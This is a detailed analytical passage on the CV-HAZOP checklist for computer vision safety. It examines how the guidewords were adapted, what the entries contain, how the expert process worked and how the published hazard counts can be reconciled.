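| Basic | More | The amount is above the expected level | The light has a higher average frequency than expected |
| Basic | Less | The amount is below the expected level | The medium is thinner than expected |
| Basic | As well as | Something extra is present | Two lamps shine on the same object |
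| Basic | Part of | Only part of something is present | One object hides part of another |
| Basic | Reverse | The opposite of the intention happens | A lamp casts a shadow instead of giving light |
| Basic | Other than | Something else takes its place completely | A lamp emits a different texture |
| Space | Where else | "Other than", for positions and directions | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
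| Space | Spatial periodic | The effect is regular in space | A lamp projects a repeating pattern |
| Space | Spatial aperiodic | The effect is irregular in space | An object has a random texture |
| Space | Close / remote | Something is near to or far from something else | Distant objects look too small |
| Space | In front of / behind | The effect depends on relative positions | One object completely hides another |
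| Time | Early / late | Something departs from the schedule | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Time | Before / after | A step is out of order relative to other events | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Time | Faster / slower | A step has the wrong timing | An object moves faster than expected |
| Time | Temporal periodic | The effect is regular in time | A lamp flickers at 50 Hz |
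| Time | Temporal aperiodic | The effect is irregular in time | A lamp cuts out at random |

Regular and irregular changes have separate guidewords because they cause different problems. Suppose a lamp flickers 100 times a second and a camera takes 30 very short exposures a second. The lamp goes through 3⅓ cycles from one exposure to the next, so the brightness of the images repeats every three frames. A program could learn that pattern. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* uses the word "learnable" for a similar case, a lamp whose position changes periodically (HID 37). If a lamp flickers because of a loose contact, its brightness changes at random and the program has no pattern to learn.

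### Guidewords that are easy to confuse

*Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a university handout, defines "more" as a quantitative increase and "as well as" as a qualitative one. In the rows on the number of light sources, "more" means that there are more lamps than expected, which can overexpose the whole image (HID 1). "As well as" means that mirrors make it look as if there are extra lamps, so a program may detect lamps that don't exist (HID 7). The mirrors can also brighten the scene, and for that effect HID 8 refers back to "more".

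The difference between the two words is clearer in the rows on intensity. One lamp that is too strong falls under "more" (HID 125), while a mixture of strong and weak lamps falls under "as well as" (HID 126), where the hazard is that the strong lamps outshine the weak ones. For example, a program could fail to find a bicycle lamp next to a car's headlamps even if the total amount of light is normal.

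"Less" and "part of" differ in the same way. Under "less", a scene has fewer lamps than expected, so some regions are too dark (HID 3). Under "part of", a piece of an expected arrangement is missing, and a program may confuse what remains with some other arrangement (HID 10). A car with one broken headlamp fits both guidewords, because it gives less light than it should and a program that recognises vehicles at night by their lamps may mistake it for a motorcycle.

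For some parameters this distinction nearly disappears. For the spectrum of a light source, "less" describes a lamp that emits only a few colours, so the scene may appear in unusual colours (HID 79). "Part of" describes a lamp that emits only part of the expected spectrum, so objects appear in different colours than expected (HID 85). A single photograph taken under an orange street lamp would illustrate both entries.

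"Where else" is a special form of "other than". In the rows on the texture of light, "other than" applies when a projector emits a completely different pattern from the expected one (HID 109), and "where else" applies when it emits the right pattern in the wrong direction (HID 110).

For the position of a light source, the experts used "where else" but not "other than", so the cross-references to "other than" in HIDs 39 and 41, on lamps that move earlier or later than expected, are faulty. The experts probably meant HID 30, the "where else" entry for a lamp in a different place than expected.

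### What the HAZOP standard already had

IEC 61882 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for HAZOP studies. Its first edition was still current when CV-HAZOP was published in 2015. The British edition, BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), reproduces the text word for word. Both list seven basic guidewords, followed by four for time: early and late, which refer to clock time, and before and after, which refer to sequence.

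Zendel and colleagues describe the ten guidewords after their seven basic ones as "adaptations and additions". Two of the ten, early/late and before/after, were already in the standard with practically the same meanings. The other eight are in neither of the standard's lists, but chemical engineers already used one of them, "where else", in place of "other than" for positions, sources and destinations. The remaining seven seem to be the group's own: the four periodic and aperiodic words, close/remote, in front of/behind, and faster/slower.

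The standard permits such additions, provided the analysts choose them before the examination begins. The AIT group's procedure meets this condition, since guidewords are defined before experts apply them. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), keeps both lists but presents them as examples. It also drops a phrase from the 2001 edition that tied the standard to a "specific set of guide words".

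The group also changed the meaning of the basic guideword "no". In the standard, it means the complete negation of the design intent, as when no water flows through a cooling pipe. In CV-HAZOP it means that no information can be derived. This makes sense of combinations such as "no position", which would otherwise be physically impossible. Every lamp has a position, but a program may be unable to determine it. HID 16, for example, describes a lamp outside the camera's view. The program can't connect a shadow in the scene with the lamp that casts it, and may mistake the shadow for an object.

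### Counting the pairs

Five of the seventeen guidewords are pairs of opposites, such as close/remote. Written out singly, the table has 22 words. Zendel and colleagues count each pair once, which gives

52 × 17 = 884

combinations of parameter and guideword. "More" and "less" are opposites too, but they count as two. The group probably followed the standard here, although the standard also lists early and late separately, as it does before and after.

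The checklist has separate rows for the two guidewords in a pair, which is often useful because they can lead to quite different images. A lamp in front of the camera may be directly visible and overexpose part of the picture (HID 45). A lamp behind the camera leaves only short shadows that are hard to see, and a program may then overlook transparent objects (HID 51). In other cases the second guideword adds nothing. For example, the entry for a pattern that a lamp projects too late (HID 119) only refers the reader to "before".

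The 2015 paper's chart of results, which gives the share of meaningful combinations for each guideword, also separates the halves, but it has 20 columns instead of 22 because it omits "early" and "late". Neither word appears in the first 131 rows of the checklist (HIDs 0 to 130) either.

The experts apparently used "before" and "after" both for events in the wrong order and for events at the wrong time. HID 40 fits the table's definition of "before", because a lamp moves away before the camera has started to record, so two events are in the wrong order. In HID 118, a projector shows its pattern too early, so by the table's definitions that row should have the guideword "early".

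The paper does not explain what happened to early/late. If the experts merged it with before/after, they worked with sixteen guidewords by the paper's way of counting, and so with 832 combinations. Counting each half of a paired guideword separately, as the chart does, gives 52 × 20 = 1,040. The published figure of 884 therefore describes the plan in the table better than the analysis behind the chart. 1,040 is the better estimate of the work needed to repeat the exercise.

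### Spectrum rows where the guidewords fit badly

HIDs 75 to 100 cover the spectrum of light sources, which is how much light a source emits at each wavelength. They are a good test of how broadly the experts could interpret the guidewords, because a spectrum has no front or back and no obvious reverse.

Several guidewords fit easily. "No" becomes a lamp of a single colour, under which a program can't distinguish any colours in the scene (HID 75). "As well as" becomes an unexpected extra peak, such as ultraviolet light that affects the sensor's electronics (HID 81). "Temporal periodic" becomes a lamp whose colour changes in a regular cycle (HID 93). HID 94, for "temporal aperiodic", also describes the change as periodic, but its consequence is unpredictable colouring, so the description was evidently copied from the row above and not updated.

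Even "more" is ambiguous. The handout mentioned above gives the example of "more reaction" in a chemical plant, which can mean a faster reaction or a larger quantity of product. Likewise, "more spectrum" could mean a higher average frequency, as in the paper's table of guidewords, or a wider range of wavelengths. The experts chose the wider range for HIDs 77 and 78. They reasoned that a lamp with a very broad spectrum emits much of its energy at wavelengths the sensor can't use, so the image may be underexposed.

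Applied to a lamp's spectrum, "reverse" means that the lamp emits no light in the expected part of the spectrum (HID 86). This is hardly the opposite of a spectrum, but it does happen. An infrared lamp can light a room brightly for a night-vision camera, while an ordinary camera with a filter that blocks infrared records almost nothing. The entry overlaps with "other than", which covers a completely different spectrum (HID 87), but the catalogue gives underexposure as the hazard for HID 86 and confusion over colours for HID 87.

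The experts applied the spatial words by treating the spectrum as a line with peaks along it. "Close" means that two peaks are so near each other that they merge (HID 95), and "remote" means that peaks which should merge are too far apart (HID 96). An ordinary colour camera would seldom detect either, because it has only three broad colour channels. The experts wrote that the hazard affects "special observers (filters)". One example would be a camera with narrow filters that tells two signal lamps apart by small differences in wavelength.

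"Faster" produced two readings. In HID 98, the lamp moves towards or away from the camera, and the Doppler effect shifts its colours, towards blue if it approaches and towards red if it recedes. For speeds far below the speed of light c, a lamp moving at speed v changes a wavelength λ by about

Δλ = λ · v / c.

For green light of 550 nanometres and a car travelling at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), the Doppler shift is about 0.0001 nanometres. A shift of 10 nanometres, still small for a colour camera, would require a speed of about 5,500 kilometres per second. No one will need this row to test a driving system, though it could matter in astronomy. The Doppler effect appears again in HID 56, under the position of a light source.

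HID 99 comes from the same guideword and is far more practical. It describes a spectrum that changes during a single exposure, so the image records a mixture of colours. Some projectors, for instance, show red, green and blue in quick succession and rely on the eye to blend them. A camera with a short exposure may catch only one of the colours, while a longer exposure will mix them.

### Whether the forced readings are worthwhile

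Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of space don't apply to many parameters, and that the time words suit the medium and the optics poorly. In their view, even these combinations inspired the experts to find interpretations that "would have been hard to find otherwise".

The spectrum rows give this view some support. Eleven of the 26 come from guidewords that don't naturally suit a spectrum: reverse, where else, the other spatial words, before, faster and slower. Of these eleven, HIDs 89 and 100 have only the word "MISSING" where the meaning should be, HIDs 92 and 97 mainly refer the reader elsewhere, and HID 91 repeats the meaning of HID 90 without giving a consequence or a hazard. Of the remaining six, HIDs 86 and 99 describe scenes that a tester could easily set up, HIDs 95 and 96 matter for unusual cameras, and another is the Doppler row. The sixth, HID 90, on evenly spaced peaks,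 gives the hazard only as "Interference", which is too vague to turn into a test image.

Only two to four of the eleven rows yield usable hazards, but an unusable row does less harm than a missing hazard. A tester can read the Doppler row and reject it in a few seconds. If the experts had left out HID 99, a tester would have had no way of noticing the gap.

A stronger objection is that the experts were under pressure to fill cells. Under the HAZOP standard, analysts should expect some empty cells, because not every combination yields a credible deviation. But one of the AIT group's goals is to maximise the number of meaningful entries, which gives experts a reason to write down a Doppler shift instead of leaving the cell blank. The rows marked "MISSING" show that they didn't always fill the cell, but the goal still makes the length of the list a poor measure of how many practical hazards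 it contains.

One alternative is to choose a shorter list of guidewords for each kind of parameter. Guiochet did this in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) for robots that work close to people, such as a motorised walker that helps patients stand up. Guiochet kept only six guidewords for the conditions that should hold before, during and after a task. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to this condition gives a case where the robot is in the wrong place and the patient may fall while trying to stand up. This task has nine conditions, so the six guidewords give 54 combinations to examine.

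A short list for the spectrum would probably have omitted "close", "remote" and "faster". The catalogue would then have lost the Doppler row, and also HIDs 95, 96 and 99 unless the experts had thought of them in some other way. Guiochet also points out that no systematic method exists for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them.

It would have been better to use all the words while looking for ideas and then remove or mark the far-fetched rows before publication. It is still uncertain whether the badly fitting words produced ideas the experts would otherwise have missed. The group could have tested this by asking a second set of experts to list hazards without guidewords, but it reports no such comparison.

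### The prompts chosen at York

Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, later adapted HAZOP for self-driving vehicles in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022). They kept nine of the standard's eleven guidewords, dropping "before" and "after", and added "intermittent", for a total of ten. They adopted none of CV-HAZOP's spatial guidewords.

This is because the AIT experts asked how the scene or the camera could differ from what was expected, while Molloy and McDermid ask how the vehicle's internal picture of its surroundings could differ from reality. For them, "less" means that the program identifies fewer objects than it should, whatever the cause. "Reverse" fits this approach better than it fits a spectrum, because it can mean that the program gets the direction of a pedestrian's movement backwards. They dropped "before" and "after" because they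 were interested in what the internal picture contains, not the order in which the program identified things.

The guideword "intermittent" came from experience. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her path. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. CV-HAZOP's nearest guideword is "temporal aperiodic", but applied to a lamp or an object it prompts an expert to think of irregular changes in the scene, whereas the irregular changes in Herzberg's case were in the software's output.

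The two sets of words can describe the same failure, one by its cause in the scene and the other by its effect on the output. Molloy and McDermid mention reflections from glass buildings as a case of "more", because they can make a program report more objects than exist. CV-HAZOP covers the same situation in HID 688, where reflections create extra copies of an object. A tester could use the CV-HAZOP row to decide what to photograph and the York prompt to decide which mistake to look for in the output.

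Molloy and McDermid also found "as well as" and "part of" very similar to "more" and "less". They suggest that analysts might eventually replace several of these words with "false positive", for something the program reports that isn't there, and "false negative", for something it misses, perhaps keeping "more" and "less" for counting errors. That simplification suits a program's output, where a reported object either exists or doesn't. It would not work for CV-HAZOP, because a lamp that is too bright and a lamp reflected in a mirror call for different test images, even if both make the program report an object that isn't there.

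## What an entry contains and how the experts wrote it

A location, a parameter and a guideword give an expert only a prompt, such as "less" applied to the position of a light source. An entry adds what the expert made of the prompt. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, each entry is one row with seven fields:

| Field | What it contains | HID 23 |
|---|---|---|
| HID | The number of the row | 23 |
| Location | The part of the model | Light Sources |
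| Guideword | The kind of deviation | Less |
| Parameter | The property that deviates | Position |
| Meaning | How the expert applied the guideword to the parameter | The light source is near the observer |
| Consequence | The direct effect of the deviation | The direction of shadows may change a lot within the scene |
| Hazard | The loss of performance or quality | The different directions may confuse the algorithm |

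Zendel and colleagues distinguish between the last two fields by treating a consequence as neutral in itself and a hazard as an actual drop in the system's performance or quality. Shadows that point in several directions do no harm unless, for instance, a program assumes that they all point away from a single sun.

The meaning in an entry can describe an apparent improvement. In HID 1154, from a table that Zendel reprints, the sensor has a higher resolution than expected. The consequence is more noise, presumably because smaller pixels each collect less light, and the program then makes more errors in interpreting the scene.

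Testers can learn from the meaning and the consequence what to set up in front of the camera, and from the hazard what to look for in the program's output. Not every row has all three. HID 48, for example, has only the word "blooming" after its meaning.

### Three headings for the last field

The last field is headed "Hazards" in the 2015 paper, "Example" in the 2017 paper and "Risk" in the full copy of the checklist. The text under the heading changed much less. For HID 125, all three versions have "Overexposure of lit objects".

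"Risk" is the least suitable of the three. Safety engineers normally use the word for a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and the entries don't include an estimate of either.

The column heading "Example" came with a new definition of a hazard. In 2015 a hazard was the text in the last column, and one meaning could lead to several hazards. In 2017 the whole row became the hazard, named by its HID, and the last column was supposed to illustrate it for a particular application, such as face detection. The group did not apply this change throughout. The 2017 paper, which Zendel reprints, still says that one meaning can lead to several hazards, and some of its examples mention no application. For instance, HID 997 describes a lens whose optical density varies in a regular pattern, and its example is just "Strong confusion of CV alg."

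The number of hazards depends on the definition. HIDs 27 and 46 both end in reflections from the camera's optics. They count as one hazard that arises in two ways under the 2015 definition, but as two hazards under the 2017 definition.

Both papers print only simplified excerpts, and the simplification can change the content. In the full copy, the light source in HID 125 is "too strong", but in the papers it shines "stronger than expected". A lamp can be stronger than expected and still give a well-exposed image. In the full version of HID 16, the program cannot locate a lamp because the lamp is out of view or because the program fails to recognise it as a lamp. The 2017 excerpt includes only the failure to detect it. The full row is therefore a better basis for building a test image.

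### A year of parallel work

Several contributors worked through the combinations independently. For each combination, a contributor wrote down at least one meaning, then looked for its direct consequences, and then for the hazards that could follow. Afterwards the group compared and discussed the results and merged them into one list. Zendel adds that the group used the discussion to make the entries consistent and remove duplicates.

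At least three of the four authors of the 2015 paper covered each location. By the paper's own count of 884 combinations, that makes at least

3 × 884 = 2,652

separate readings, not counting those of the outside experts. At ten minutes each, they would take 442 hours, or about 14 working days per author. The whole exercise took a year, including meetings and discussions, so the experts probably fitted it in beside other work. The paper gives no dates for that year. However, a poster by AIT (2014) already describes the analysis as done.

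The group kept a combination as "meaningful" if any one contributor found a sensible interpretation, and called it "meaningless" only if nobody did. This rule suits a search for unfamiliar hazards, because a majority vote would tend to remove ideas that only one person had. The rule also means an entry may not represent an agreed view. The 2015 paper gives no figures on how often the contributors agreed, so a reader cannot tell whether one person or five thought of an entry.

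The rule also conflicts with the instruction to write at least one meaning for every combination. If everyone had followed that instruction, no combination could have been meaningless. In practice, the experts left some combinations out.

The number of participants is slightly uncertain. The paper has four authors, who thank six other people for extensive contributions to the analysis: Lawitzky, Wichert and Feiten of Siemens in Munich, Köthe of Heidelberg, Fischer of Fraunhofer IPA, and Zinner of AIT. That makes ten, not counting Cho and Beham, who are thanked for help with the stereo example. However, Zendel and colleagues write in their ERCIM News article that "nine computer vision experts" conducted the analysis.

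The figure of nine has at least two possible explanations. The article has three authors, not including Herzner, and those three plus the six acknowledged contributors make nine. Alternatively, the figure may include only computer vision specialists, since the 2015 paper describes the contributors' expertise as also covering testing and analysis. That count could also exclude Herzner, who co-wrote a paper on generating software tests. The figure could also be a miscount. Ten is the better figure to use because it comes from counting named people.

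### One parameter in full: the position of a light source

HIDs 16 to 58 cover the position of a light source. These 43 rows show what the procedure produced:

| Guideword | HIDs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | 16–18 | The position is unknown (16), or the source is infinitely far away (17, 18) |
| More | 19–20 | The source is far from the scene |
| Less | 21–24 | The source is near the observer |
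| As well as | 25 | The source needs several positions to describe it |
| Part of | 26–29 | Only part of the source is visible |
| Where else | 30–33 | The source is in an unexpected place (30–32), or has no precise position (33) |
| Spatial periodic | 34–35 | "MISSING" |
| Spatial aperiodic | 36 | "MISSING" |
| Temporal periodic | 37 | The position changes in a regular cycle |
| Temporal aperiodic | 38 | The position changes irregularly |
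| Before | 39–40 | The source moves along its path too early (39), or leaves before recording starts (40) |
| After | 41–42 | The source moves along its path too late (41), or appears after recording ends (42) |
| In front of | 43–48 | Another source stands in front of the expected one (43, 44), or the source is in the scene, in front of the observer (45–48) |
| Behind | 49–53 | Another source stands behind the expected one (49), or the source is behind the observer (50–53) |
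| Faster | 54–56 | The source moves faster than expected |
| Slower | 57–58 | The source moves more slowly than expected |

Excluding the three "MISSING" rows, the experts derived 20 meanings from 14 guidewords, and 40 rows from those meanings. The list grows when an expert finds a second meaning for a guideword, and when one meaning has several effects.

There are no rows here for the guidewords "reverse", "other than", "close", "remote", "early" or "late". "Where else" takes the place of "other than" for positions. The experts probably skipped "close" and "remote" because they had already used "less" and "more" for near and far. A position has no obvious opposite, which would explain why "reverse" is missing.

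**No.** "No position" has two meanings with little in common. In HID 16, the program has no information about the source's position. In HIDs 17 and 18, the source is so distant that its rays are parallel, and the program may well have its exact direction, as with the sun. This second meaning is an extreme case of "more", and the rows for "more" refer back to "no".

The hazard in HID 17 concerns rendering, where treating a source as infinitely distant can produce the wrong shadows. If a lamp hangs at height H, a post of height h at a horizontal distance x from the lamp casts a shadow of length

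s = h · x / (H − h).

If a lamp is 6 metres high and two posts are each 2 metres high, a post 4 metres from the lamp casts a 2-metre shadow and one 12 metres away casts a 6-metre shadow. A renderer that uses parallel rays would make the two shadows equally long and point them in the same direction. This error cannot occur in a photograph of a real lamp. The row is evidently left over from the catalogue's origin as part of an image generator, and so is the remark in HID 53 that the camera's own shadow "has to be modelled" if it matters to the application.

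HID 18 mentions no harm, only that light from such a distant source does not measurably dim across the scene, which is usually an advantage.

**More and less.** The light that reaches a surface from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance. With a lamp mounted on the camera, an object 2 metres away receives 100 times as much light as one 20 metres away. For sunlight, the same 18 metres make a difference of less than one part in a billion. If the lamp gives the nearer object a brightness of 250 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, an equally pale object at 20 metres has a brightness of about 2 or 3. In HID 22, only the parts of the scene close to the lamp get enough light. According to HID 21, one image can then be overexposed and underexposed at once.

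In these rows, "more" refers to the distance from the scene and "less" to the distance from the observer, so they are not exact opposites. A lamp on a camera that films a faraway wall is far from the scene but near the observer. It therefore meets the conditions of both HID 19, where the lighting may be too weak, and HID 21, where it may be too strong.

**As well as and part of.** AIT defines the position of a light source as one emphasised point, such as its centre of gravity. This definition fits long or scattered sources badly, which is presumably what HID 25 is about. A point has no parts, so "part of position" makes no literal sense. The experts took it to mean that the camera sees only part of the lamp, for example because the edge of the image cuts through it. The four hazards they list are overexposure of parts of the image, reflections from the optics, blooming, and confusion with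 another light source. Blooming happens when a very bright spot overloads some of the sensor's pixels and their charge spills into neighbouring ones.

The guideword "In front of" has the most rows, six, because the experts asked what the lamp could be in front of. In HIDs 43 and 44, the lamp is in front of another lamp, the one the designers expected, and the wrong side of objects may be lit. In HIDs 45 to 48, it is in front of the camera, and the hazards are overexposure around the lamp, reflections from the optics, streaks that seem to radiate from the lamp, and blooming.

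**Behind.** A lamp behind the camera shines in almost the same direction as the camera looks, so uneven surfaces show little shading, and a program may miss small bumps that have the same colour as their surroundings (HID 50). A shiny surface that faces the camera squarely may reflect the lamp straight back and be overexposed (HID 52), as a window often is in a flash photograph. The spatial guidewords were useful here because a tester could stage each of these scenes in an afternoon.

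### Rows with nothing of their own

HIDs 34, 35 and 36 have only the word "MISSING" in place of a meaning. It is unclear from the checklist whether the experts found no meaning or intended to add one later. There may have been nothing to add, since a single point cannot form a regular pattern in space and HID 12, under the number of light sources, already covers lamps in a regular arrangement. Oddly, "spatial periodic" has two such rows. Perhaps the group deleted the text of two entries but kept their rows. Each placeholder has its own HID, so the highest HID in the catalogue overstates how many hazards it describes.

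Another 13 of the 43 rows depend on other rows. Nine (HIDs 20, 24, 25, 32, 33 and 39 to 42) contain a meaning and then only a reference. For example, a lamp near the observer has the same effect as too many lamps, so its row has only "See More Num" after the meaning. HIDs 19 and 43 have their own consequence but refer to other rows for the hazard. For HIDs 44 and 49, the experts wrote that the effect could be the same as for "less" or "more", depending on how strong the other lamp is. Only 27 of the 43 rows describe an effect without relying on another row.

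Cross-references save repetition, but some are hard to follow. In HID 40, a lamp moves away before the camera starts to record, and the entry refers the reader elsewhere with "See Less". Under the same parameter, "less" means that a lamp is near the observer. The first row for that meaning describes light that is too strong, and the last, HID 24, refers to the rows for too many lamps. A reader who follows the references literally therefore ends up at an overexposed image, even though the lamp in HID 40 has gone. The experts almost certainly meant "less" for the number of light sources, where HID 3 describes light that is too faint. HID 42, in which a lamp arrives after the recording has ended, has the same flaw.

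Other references are incomplete in a different way. HID 25 refers to "Num", the number of light sources, without a guideword, so it could mean any of 16 rows. HID 33 refers to the first meaning of "where else", but the meanings are not numbered in the rows. HID 68, on the area of a light source, also refers to "Num", and the matching row is HID 12, which in turn depends on other parameters.

The experts wrote these references with guidewords and parameters instead of row numbers. "See HID 3" would have removed the doubt in HID 40, but numbers do not prevent copying mistakes. Zendel reprints a list for stereo vision that gives HID 63 the guideword "faster", the parameter "position" and the text of HID 54. The description written for stereo vision is about a long, thin lamp such as a neon tube, which fits the real HID 63, where the area of a lamp is small in one respect and large in another.

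### Restatements and loose wording

Duplicates remained after the merging. HIDs 26, 27 and 28, for a partly visible lamp, list overexposure, reflections from the optics and blooming, and so do HIDs 45, 46 and 48, for a lamp in front of the camera. The edge of the image cuts off the lamp only in the first group, but the damage to the image is of the same kind. HID 33, where nobody can assign the lamp a precise position, is close to HID 16, where its position is unknown. For a lamp that moves too slowly, HID 57 has "Overexposure" and HID 58 has "Too much light". In HID 125, these are the hazard and the consequence of a single row.

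This affects anyone who measures a dataset by the number of rows it covers. One photograph of a low sun half outside the frame, with streaks, reflections and blooming around it, could count as an example of HIDs 26 to 28 and 45 to 48. Those are seven of the 27 rows that describe an effect of their own. A stricter tester might accept only HIDs 26 to 28 because the sun isn't fully in the picture, and both readings are consistent with the catalogue.

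Some rows make little sense when read from left to right. For a lamp that moves faster than expected, the three rows are:

| HID | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | The source stays at a place for a shorter time | Too weak light |
| 55 | Relativistic effects | Underexposure |
| 56 | Doppler shift | Motion blur |

The first row is reasonable. If a moving lamp passes a spot in half the expected time, the spot may receive only half the expected light during the exposure. But relativistic effects do not make an ordinary image too dark, and a Doppler shift changes colours without blurring anything. Most likely, the experts made one list of consequences and one list of hazards for the same meaning, and the table puts them side by side even though the items do not correspond. HID 7 has a similar mismatch. Its consequence is that mirrors make the shadows more complex, and its hazard is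 that the program detects too many light sources.

A tester should therefore read all the rows with the same meaning together. "Too weak light" and "underexposure" describe the same problem. Someone who reads HID 56 alone might reject it because of the Doppler shift and so miss the motion blur, which is a real hazard of a fast-moving lamp.

Even the guideword field can be ambiguous. The checklist prints the first guideword as "No (not none)", which agrees with the group's definition of "no" as a lack of information rather than a lack of the thing itself. But in the first row, HID 0, "no" means a scene without any light sources, which is "none". HID 537, on the number of objects, follows the definition, since the scene contains objects but the program can't determine how many. HID 0 therefore calls for an image of a dark room, while HID 537 might call for one of a heap of tangled cables.

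*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, a later paper by the group that Zendel reprints, acknowledges that different analysts may read the same entry "in considerably different ways". To address this, the group rewrote the relevant entries for one task at a time.

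## How many entries there are and where they lie

The AIT group has published several totals for the catalogue, and they don't all count the same thing:

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 884 | 2015 paper | Combinations of 52 parameters and 17 guidewords |
| 947 | 2015 paper | Entries that the experts considered "unique and meaningful" |
| More than 900 | 2015 and 2017 papers | "Individual hazards" |
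| More than 1,000 | ERCIM News article from before the 2015 paper; abstract of the 2023 thesis | Entries |
| 1,470 | 2023 thesis | Entries in the full online checklist |

"More than 900" is evidently 947 rounded down, and "more than 1,000" is consistent with 1,470, so only the totals 884, 947 and 1,470 need explaining.

### How 884 combinations gave 947 entries

Zendel and colleagues allowed the experts to give a combination more than one meaning. For example, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* lists three situations for the guideword "after" applied to the intensity of a light source: a lamp may come on after the camera has taken the picture (HID 133), take too long to reach full brightness (HID 134), or have aged and now give a different light than when it was new (HID 135). Other combinations produced no entries.

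The medium, for example, has five parameters, which form 100 combinations with the 20 guidewords in the 2015 paper's chart. Of these, 58 have at least one row, and together they have 67 different meanings. The meanings take up most of the medium's 97 rows because a meaning gets an extra row for each further consequence or hazard. Four rows have only a reference instead of a meaning.

### Why the checklist has 1,470 rows

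The difference between 947 and 1,470 is 523 rows. Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2017 paper explains it, so the explanation below is inferred from the checklist.

The group seems to have counted the same list in two ways. The ERCIM News article mentioned more than a thousand entries before the paper with the figure of 947 came out. The 2017 journal paper, which Zendel reprints, gives the total as more than 900, yet one of its examples is HID 997. The numbering starts at 0, so if it had no gaps, the list had at least 998 rows by then. Some rows may well have been added after 2015, since the group said it would update the list.

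Perhaps the figure of 947 leaves out rows that have no content of their own. The Light Sources and Medium locations (HIDs 0 to 274) make a convenient sample of 275 rows:

| Kind of row | Number |
|---|---|
| Describes an effect without relying on another row | 188 |
| Describes part of an effect and refers to another row for the rest | 27 |
| Has only a reference, with or without a meaning before it | 52 |
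| Has "MISSING" as its meaning | 5 |
| Repeats a meaning and is otherwise blank | 3 |

Placeholders, blank rows and rows with only a reference make up 60 of the 275 rows, or 22%. If the rest of the checklist were similar, excluding such rows would leave about 1,150. Another 27 of the 275 partly rely on other rows, and excluding rows like these as well would lower the estimate to about 1,005, which is much closer to 947 but still too high.

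The sample probably understates the number of blank rows. The Object location has 29 among its 261 rows, compared with three in the whole sample. Under Objects, HIDs 632 to 635 only repeat the meaning of HID 631, which describes an object that hides another and is closer to the camera than expected. Leaving out rows without content could therefore explain most or possibly all of the difference.

A simpler explanation is that the group counted meanings in 2015 and rows later. The 275 rows of the sample contain 175 different meanings. At the same rate, the full checklist would have about 935, which is 12 fewer than the published figure. Adding the Object and Electronics locations brings the sample to 694 rows and 422 meanings, and lowers the estimate to about 894. In 24 of these rows, the experts wrote a reference where the meaning should be. If each reference counts as a separate meaning,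 the estimate becomes 945.

That near-perfect match is partly luck, since classifying a few dozen doubtful rows differently would change the result. But the wording of the 2015 paper supports the same interpretation. Zendel and colleagues write that entries can include several consequences and hazards per meaning. A row of the checklist has space for only one consequence and one hazard, so such an "entry" can take up several rows. "Unique" would then mean that the group counted each meaning once, and "meaningful" that somebody had found an interpretation for the combination.

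On this reading, the experts thought of 947 different deviations and needed 1,470 lines to write them down. The phrase "individual hazards" in the paper's abstract counts against this reading, because by the 2015 definition one meaning could have several hazards, but the abstract may just be loosely worded. In any case, there was a working list of 947 entries, because six experts later sorted the entries for stereo vision into groups that add up to exactly that number.

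### Rows at each location

The checklist is in order of location, so each location has an unbroken range of HIDs:

| Location | HIDs | Rows | Parameters | Rows per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | 0–177 | 178 | 8 | 22 |
| Medium | 178–274 | 97 | 5 | 19 |
| Object | 275–535 | 261 | 10 | 26 |
| Objects | 536–770 | 235 | 7 | 34 |
| Observer - Optomechanics | 771–1118 | 348 | 12 | 29 |
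| Observer - Electronics | 1119–1276 | 158 | 5 | 32 |
| Algorithm | 1277–1469 | 193 | 6 | 32 |
| All locations | 0–1469 | 1,470 | 53 | 28 |

Just over half of the rows (771) concern the scene in front of the camera, about a third (506) concern the camera, and the remaining 193 concern the program and its computer.

The number of rows mostly depends on how many parameters the experts chose. Optomechanics has the most parameters and the most rows. Lenses alone have two parameters and 48 rows, about half as many rows as the whole medium, which includes fog, smoke, rain and water. Row counts don't measure how much trouble each source causes. If the experts had split particles into raindrops, dust and snow, the medium would have many more rows without being any more hazardous.

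Rows per parameter vary less, from 19 for the medium to 34 for Objects. Part of this difference comes from how many guidewords made sense at each location.

### Which guidewords gave results

The chart in the 2015 paper has one row for each location and one column for each guideword. Each cell gives the share of the location's parameters for which the guideword led to a meaningful interpretation. If "faster" works for two of the medium's five parameters, the cell's value is 0.4. When a location has only five parameters, one parameter changes the value by 0.2, so small differences between locations mean little.

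Zendel and colleagues conclude from the chart that most of the basic guidewords score reasonably high and that "close" and "remote" don't apply to the camera's electronics.

The checklist can be used to test both conclusions and the group's view that the guidewords about time suit the medium and the optomechanics poorly. The next table shows how many combinations have at least one row with a meaning or a reference, leaving out those with only a placeholder, a blank row or "n/a".

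| Location | Basic guidewords | Guidewords about space | Guidewords about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | 45 of 56 (80%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Medium | 28 of 35 (80%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Object | 63 of 70 (90%) | 34 of 70 (49%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Objects | 44 of 49 (90%) | 39 of 49 (80%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |
| Observer - Optomechanics | 75 of 84 (89%) | 49 of 84 (58%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
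| Observer - Electronics | 34 of 35 (97%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Algorithm | 40 of 42 (95%) | 19 of 42 (45%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| All locations | 329 of 371 (89%) | 197 of 371 (53%) | 224 of 318 (70%) |

This count won't match the chart exactly. It includes combinations with only a cross-reference, and the group may have judged some cells differently or changed the list after drawing the chart.

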